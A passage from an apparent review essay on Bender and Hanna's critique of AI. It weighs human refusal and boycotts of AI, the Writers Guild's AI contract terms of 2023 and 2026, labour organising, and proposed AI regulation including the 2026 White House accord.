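In the February slides she also argues that each refusal makes it easier for the same person, and for others, to refuse again. She suggests that people also say what they are for, such as authenticity, accountability, human connection and credit for artists. Refusal could plausibly spread this way. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 85% of the visual artists polled refused to use generative AI at all. This may be an example, but artists also stand to lose work to generative AI, so the figure doesn't show that they were following one another.

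### Is there a middle ground?

By August 2026 Bender had lost patience with people who acknowledge the harms and still defend "ethical" or "responsible" use. In Bender and Muldowney (2026), *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, she and the journalist Decca Muldowney call that position untenable, because it means "carrying water" for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the rest. Bender (2026) announced the piece as a guide to moving "towards firm 'AI' resistance". It lists six things that tend to come up when people defend the middle:

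1. Defensiveness: they hear criticism of a system as an accusation that its users are bad people.
2. Righteousness: they point to a real need, such as health advice for people who can't get it, and treat doubts about the product as indifference to the need.
3. Whataboutism: they answer a complaint about data centres by asking whether the critic eats meat or flies.
4. Tone policing: they warn that strong statements will turn other people away.
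5. Wishcasting: they cite a scientific success from someone else's field, often without knowing which technology produced it.
6. Exceptionalism: they agree that the tools are dangerous for most people but say that they themselves know how to be careful.

Some of these are plain errors that are easy to find. *Dream machine* (2026), a polemic against the backlash in the arts, stresses that the studios and record labels now defending artists' rights have long exploited artists. That is true, but it doesn't help an illustrator who has lost her commissions.

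Bender and Muldowney list other replies without answering them. They suspect that people who warn about tone are really saying that they feel uncomfortable, but the warning could be correct even if they are. They answer defensive users by saying that they criticise systems and companies, not users' personal ethics, which is hard to reconcile with the book's advice to troll a friend. They ask careful users how they could know that they are safe. Skirgård, who also uses a language model to find bugs in her code, can check the results by running the code. The question is a good one when applied to her own skills, because it is much harder for her to check whether she is slowly losing the ability to find bugs herself.

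The reply about needs matters most. Bender and Muldowney are right that a real problem doesn't make a proposed solution effective or worth its drawbacks. But a blind person may want to know what is in a photograph from a relative when nobody is around to ask. If software describes it well enough, refusing to use the software deprives that person of help every day and barely affects the company. Bender and Muldowney suggest asking how else the need might be met, "or at least partially met", but sometimes it won't be. The book handled this better because, as Mulvihill reports it, the duty to resist falls on those who are in a position to.

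Bender and Muldowney offer two ways to leave the middle position. The first is disaggregation, which means treating technologies separately instead of grouping them as "AI". Their example is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text. Reporters used OCR long before chatbots, and anyone who stops calling it "AI" can keep using it without having to defend other technologies given that label. Bender and Muldowney concede that a general-purpose model can do roughly the same job, but they deny that this justifies generative AI in research or journalism.

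Disaggregation no longer supports Bender and Hanna's argument here. If people should judge each use of AI by its task, then a historian who finds that a general model reads old handwriting better than her OCR program has a good case for using the model. The remaining objections concern who made the model, what data they used and the environmental harm involved. These objections are serious, but they apply to the supplier, and a historian who weighs them for each use is taking a middle position.

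The second way out, examining one's values, addresses those objections. Bender and Muldowney say scholars should ask what they value about taking part in scholarship and what stands in their way. Journalists should ask what the tool offers that existing methods don't, whether that outweighs the ethical problems, and what evidence they have that it works. These are good questions, and careful people will answer them differently, but Bender and Muldowney write as if each had only one answer.

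### Does refusing "AI" strengthen the hype?

Luccioni and LaCroix share much of the book's outlook and cite it on the history of the term "AI", but they criticise protests against "AI". The term refers to no single thing, so people who march against it make a loose collection of software, companies and data centres look like one powerful agent. The companies like to present it that way, and a product that might end civilisation sounds valuable. The same vagueness lets executives promise that "AI" will fix the climate, when the programs most useful to climate science are mostly small and have little in common with the models that fill new data centres. Luccioni and LaCroix found this confusion on the protesters' placards, which showed killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use.

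Bender and Hanna can say that they have always recommended disaggregation, but Bender's slogans in 2026 are about refusing and resisting "AI". Only the quotation marks show that she doesn't believe in it, and people can't hear them when the slogans are chanted. Writing About Our Generation's *On Refusing AI* offers a better defence, which is that the term is nebulous but most people understand well enough that it stands for Silicon Valley's effort to sell chatbots and automate jobs. Luccioni and LaCroix also present no evidence that protest has raised any company's value or made anyone more impressed by its products. Some of the opposition they describe had a specific aim and achieved it, as when San Francisco and New York State paused the construction of data centres.

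### Can refusal work as a boycott?

Alice Cecile, a programmer and former ecologist, agrees with nearly all of the book's charges, including those about surveillance, exploited labour and carbon emissions. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (Cecile, 2026), she tells fellow critics that "we cannot boycott it out of existence". She writes that refusal is understandable and might help, but that it will not work, and that people who care about the harms need to try to shape a technology that is going to exist.

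Hanna supplied some of the best evidence for this view when she pointed out on Because Language that companies add AI to subscriptions employers already pay for, such as Google's office software or Zoom, and charge a little more. The employer then pays for the AI features even if an employee never uses them. A boycott also asks each person to give up a benefit now for a result that depends on millions of others, and the people who gain most from the product will be the last to join.

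Tech Policy Press' *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* argues that AI's ubiquity is not inevitable "if enough of us don't engage", which is true but doesn't explain how to get enough people to refuse. Refusal is more likely to work where there are few buyers or the audience has a choice. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the first cinema release made entirely with AI, a Chinese film, failed at the box office in October 2026, although films fail for many reasons. Strategic refusal can also succeed without abolishing anything, for example by keeping chatbots out of one classroom or magazine. In most workplaces the employer chooses the software, so refusal is effective only if enough employees refuse together, which they can do through a union contract.

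## Collective action at work and the laws the authors favour

Bender and Hanna recommend union contracts because they expect employers to use AI to justify layoffs. Hanna told GeekWire that managers imagine the tools can take over many tasks, lay workers off on that basis, and then "rehire them back as gig workers" or find someone else in the supply chain to do the work. This can happen even if the software works badly, because an employer only has to believe that it works, or find it convenient to say so.

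The evidence from 2025 mostly supports them. Mark Hurst's radio show Techtonic cites a study of 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces in the notes to *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025). The study found that AI users saved 3% of their time on average, and that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached their pay. Hanna also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise productivity by roughly 0.05% a year for ten years and thought it might widen the gap between income from capital and income from work.

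But the Danish figures cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and they measure time saved and pay, not whether jobs got worse. AI agents have since become much better at self-contained freelance projects, so replacement is a more realistic threat to freelancers than it was when Hanna spoke. Some employees also fear being replaced. In April 2026, newsroom workers at ProPublica walked out for 24 hours because management would not rule out AI-related layoffs, the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 reported.

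### What the screenwriters won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, struck for nearly five months in 2023. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Bender and Hanna present the strike as a protest against paying writers a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts, even when the changes amounted to a new script. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that revising a script pays much less than writing one. A studio could therefore generate a poor draft with AI and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate.

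The Guild first proposed that nobody could use AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. The deal that ended the strike included these terms, set out in WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* (the MBA is the Minimum Basic Agreement, the union's main contract):

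1. AI can't write or rewrite "literary material", and its output doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or rights.
2. A writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require it.
3. The company must tell a writer if any material it hands over is wholly or partly AI-generated.
4. The Guild reserves the right to argue that the contract or other law prohibits training AI on writers' work.

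The first term removes most of a studio's reason to generate a screenplay, though it doesn't stop the studio from doing so. According to the Guild's *Know Your Rights* page, a studio can't hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay a rewrite fee, because the contract treats that person as the first writer.

Hanna told GeekWire that such contracts let workers refuse to work with any synthetic media and decide where and when it is deployed, "if at all". The writers' contract doesn't go that far. A writer can refuse to use ChatGPT, but the studio can still supply generated material as long as it says so. The pay clause is a good starting point for workers elsewhere who want to copy the contract, because it protects writers without requiring them to stop anyone from using the software.

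In 2023 the television writer Mike Schur, who sat on the bargaining committee, feared that the studios might decide before the next negotiations that they didn't need writers. The studios did bargain again in 2026, and Ulaby's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reported that the two sides reached a deal in less than a month. Union members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA West's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026).

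The new contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds one. According to WGA West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a company must notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the contract doesn't guarantee payment. The A.V. Club called the summary "fairly light" on AI in *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*.

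The Guild's health fund was a more urgent problem, and the Guild won a projected $280 million in new company contributions for it. It also raised the minimum fee for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay, to $57,500 on a high-budget film. The higher fee helps with the old problem of underpaid rewrites, even when a person rather than AI wrote the bad draft. The contract runs until May 2030, which is a long time to rely on terms that mostly date from 2023.

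### Nurses, and workers without a contract

Hanna's second example is National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States. She told GeekWire that its contracts, like the writers', give workers the right to be informed about synthetic media and to refuse it. GeekWire doesn't name a hospital or quote a clause, and Hanna overstates what the writers' contract provides, so nurses should check the wording of their own contracts before relying on these rights.

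Nurses also need different protections than screenwriters do. If a program wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, paying the nurse more doesn't help the patient. A useful clause would require the hospital to consult nurses before buying the program and would bar the hospital from disciplining nurses who overrule the program.

A union contract, unlike a company's promise, gives workers someone to complain to. The writers' contract has a panel of arbitrators to hear claims, and the 2026 deal provided for five new ones in Los Angeles and five in New York. Disclosure is the hardest term to enforce, because a writer can't reliably tell whether an outline came from a chatbot. The Guild asks members to report what they are given. It also tells them to refuse AI transcription of a pitch meeting, since a transcript is in effect unpaid written work. Refusing is much easier for a writer who can cite union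 advice than for one with only a personal objection.

The contract doesn't require studios to make films, however. WGA West says the industry's contraction has reduced the number of jobs, and it doesn't attribute this to AI. The contract also leaves open whether companies may train AI on scripts without permission, so the Guild is pursuing that question in court. In October 2026 it filed briefs supporting The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI.

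Most workers have no such contract. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. Some unions are extending the protection. WGA East, for example, has won AI clauses in several online media contracts. But self-employed designers, who do the kind of work that AI agents are becoming able to do, can break American competition law if they agree on rates.

Data workers, many of whom live in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, are even less able to bargain as Hollywood workers did. *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) describes a letter asking nine companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, about underpaid and overworked data workers. The letter drew attention to these workers but gave them no rights. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which Techtonic's notes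 also list, has data workers investigate their own workplaces. This could be a first step towards organising, because people who do similar tasks for different contractors may not know what the others are paid.

### The Luddites

Mulvihill reports that Bender and Hanna support the duty to resist (pp. 190–191) with the examples of the Luddites, Black and Indigenous resistance, and feminist organising.

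The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many had worked with machines all their lives, though people now use the name for anyone who dislikes technology. They objected to employers who used machines to cut wages and make poor cloth with untrained labour. Unions were illegal, so breaking a stocking frame was one of the few ways to put pressure on its owner.

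The comparison with the Luddites suits the writers, who also accepted the technology and fought over the terms of its use. It is less encouraging about the chances of winning. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the movement collapsed. The Luddites could not legally bargain or vote, and today's workers are better off on both counts. This is a good reason to pair workplace action with legislation, as Bender and Hanna do.

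### Three principles for legislation

According to Mulvihill, the book sets out three principles on page 176. Governments should enforce existing laws without exempting AI, set bright-line rules against unacceptable uses, and make companies prove that their products are not harmful.

*Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), a framework from the AI Now Institute, which researches the power of technology companies, lists the same three principles in the same order and nearly the same words. It came out almost two years before the book and is very probably the source, though Mulvihill doesn't mention it. It also includes the detail missing from the short version.

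Enforcing existing law means, for example, that a landlord who screens tenants with software must still obey the Fair Housing Act. The framework also praises the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for making companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. This principle is the easiest to defend because it requires no new law and no agreement about what AI is.

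The proposed bans cover emotion recognition, predictive policing, face recognition in public spaces, social scoring, and fully automated hiring, firing and management. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to weigh risks, since an inspector only has to show that someone did what is banned. The difficulty is defining what is banned. An employer can get around a ban on "fully automated" firing by having a manager click "approve" on every recommendation, so the law would have to require that the manager has the time, information and authority to disagree. A ban on public face recognition would also stop police from using it to look for a missing child.

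The third principle is the most ambitious. The framework models it on the approval of new medicines, in which a company must show that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for an intended use, not that it will never do harm, which nobody can prove. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. AI Now Institute says the comparison is not necessarily a call for an equivalent agency for AI. The model fits a program that looks for early signs of disease well, but it fits a general chatbot badly because a chatbot has no single intended use. Disaggregation would help here, because regulators could require proof for each high-stakes use, such as advising on a drug dose, and exempt low-stakes uses such as writing birthday poems.

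### Transparency, disclosure, recourse and data protection

Bender and Hanna told GeekWire that they also want transparency, disclosure, accountability and a quick way to put automated decisions right, and they named the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model for protecting personal data. Each of these can be turned into a specific rule:

- Transparency: a company must document what data it trained a system on and how well the system performs. Under AI Now Institute's version, a public copy would go into a federal database.
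- Disclosure: people must know when they are looking at synthetic media, and when automated pattern matching played a part in a decision about them.
- Recourse: a person can have a human review an automated decision and can contest it. The GDPR already grants this for decisions that are made solely by software and have legal or similarly serious effects.
- Data protection: a company may not collect sensitive data beyond what it strictly needs to provide the service someone asked for.

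The first two rules come almost directly from *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (Bender, 2023), which she gave to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 18 October 2023. She also asked for recourse and for public funding of research into technology's effects on society. She argued that a program can't take responsibility for what it produces, so the law should make clear which person or organisation is accountable in every case.

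Bender's testimony was milder than the book. She did not propose bans or ask that companies prove their products safe before selling them, and she spoke of channelling innovation "towards the benefit of society". The AI Now Institute had published its framework two months earlier, so she could have drawn on its tougher proposals. She may have chosen requests that members of both parties could accept.

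Three weeks before that hearing, Bender gave opening remarks at an online meeting. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Hosted a Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2023) describes the meeting's subject as the short-term and long-term risks of AI for the labour market. Her page of talks, the University of Washington's *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs*, gives the title as "AI in the Workplace: New Crisis or Longstanding Challenge". The book's use of the Luddites suggests that she and Hanna lean towards "longstanding challenge".

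In July 2025 Bender spoke at a hearing of a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy. The European Parliament's *Generative AI and Democracy* (2025) says the hearing dealt with deepfakes and foreign manipulation of public opinion. Of the four rules, disclosure is the most relevant to that problem, but people running a disinformation campaign won't label their synthetic videos.

### Would the rules slow useful innovation?

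The usual objection is that such rules would delay products people need. Bender and Hanna reply that AI's promoters want to avoid rules that might limit their "power and capital", and that some even call fast innovation a moral duty because they think AI will save everyone (p. 177). Bender and Hanna argue that fast innovation is already doing harm (pp. 177–178). They cite the use of AI as a pretext to surveil, arrest and deport people, the environmental damage from data centres, and hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's "full self-driving" software, which they say the company tests on bystanders.

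This shows that rapid deployment harms people, which promoters often leave out, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless. Crashes by self-driving cars, for instance, need to be compared with crashes by human drivers over the same distance and on similar roads. Delaying the cars leads to more deaths if they crash less often than people do, and fewer if they crash more often.

AI Now Institute criticises complicated auditing schemes for overburdening small companies, but its own third principle would require extensive testing and paperwork before launch, which Google can afford far more easily than a start-up. Requiring them only for uses where someone could lose their job, home, liberty or health would solve much of this problem. The bans would also slow innovation, but that is their purpose, and people who think police should never use software to predict crimes won't regret the lost progress.

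### The White House accord

American policy has gone in a different direction. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves* (Saunders, 2026) contrasts this approach with making safety Congress's job. On 29 September companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

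The accord does poorly against the three principles. It doesn't change existing law, and a voluntary commitment can't be a bright-line rule. The auditors come closest to meeting the third principle, since somebody outside the company will at least examine its work. But the AI Now Institute distrusts auditors hired by companies, because it thinks relying on them strengthens the industry and makes it harder for regulators to enforce the law. It prefers independent auditors with full access to systems and data, and public reports. The timetable is also odd, because the auditors are due before the minimum standards. None of these steps offers anything to people harmed by automated decisions.

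The accord's advantage is speed. Six competing companies agreed to outside audits within about two months of signing, while Congress has been holding hearings since 2023. If the auditors publish their findings, legislators could also use them to decide what a binding rule should require.

Bender and Hanna would also object to its name, which is far from "automation", the word they prefer. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" but left the legal definition unchanged.

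### The authors on Congress in November 2026

In *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, Bender and Hanna (2023) criticised that year's congressional hearings for dwelling on the probability of doom while data privacy laws were overdue. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had co-chaired the hearing where Bender testified, published a draft bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026. It would require large developers to keep the government informed about their most advanced models but also restrict what states can regulate, according to Novak (2026) in *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

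By November they were criticising Democrats as well. The notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) say that voters widely rejected AI boosters and new data centres in the elections, and that leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "grifters" in "AI safety". The title mocks the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill on building permits that critics call a giveaway to data centres.

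Their suspicion of industry is understandable when companies help to write the rules. But many people who worry about AI safety also support the book's third principle, that developers should show a system is safe before they release it. The framework Bender and Hanna appear to have borrowed from even mentions existential risk as one reason for strict rules, a subject Bender called "a deflection and a distraction" in her testimony. Legislators can vote for testing before release without settling that dispute, and a bill that makes companies prove their products safe will probably need votes from both camps.
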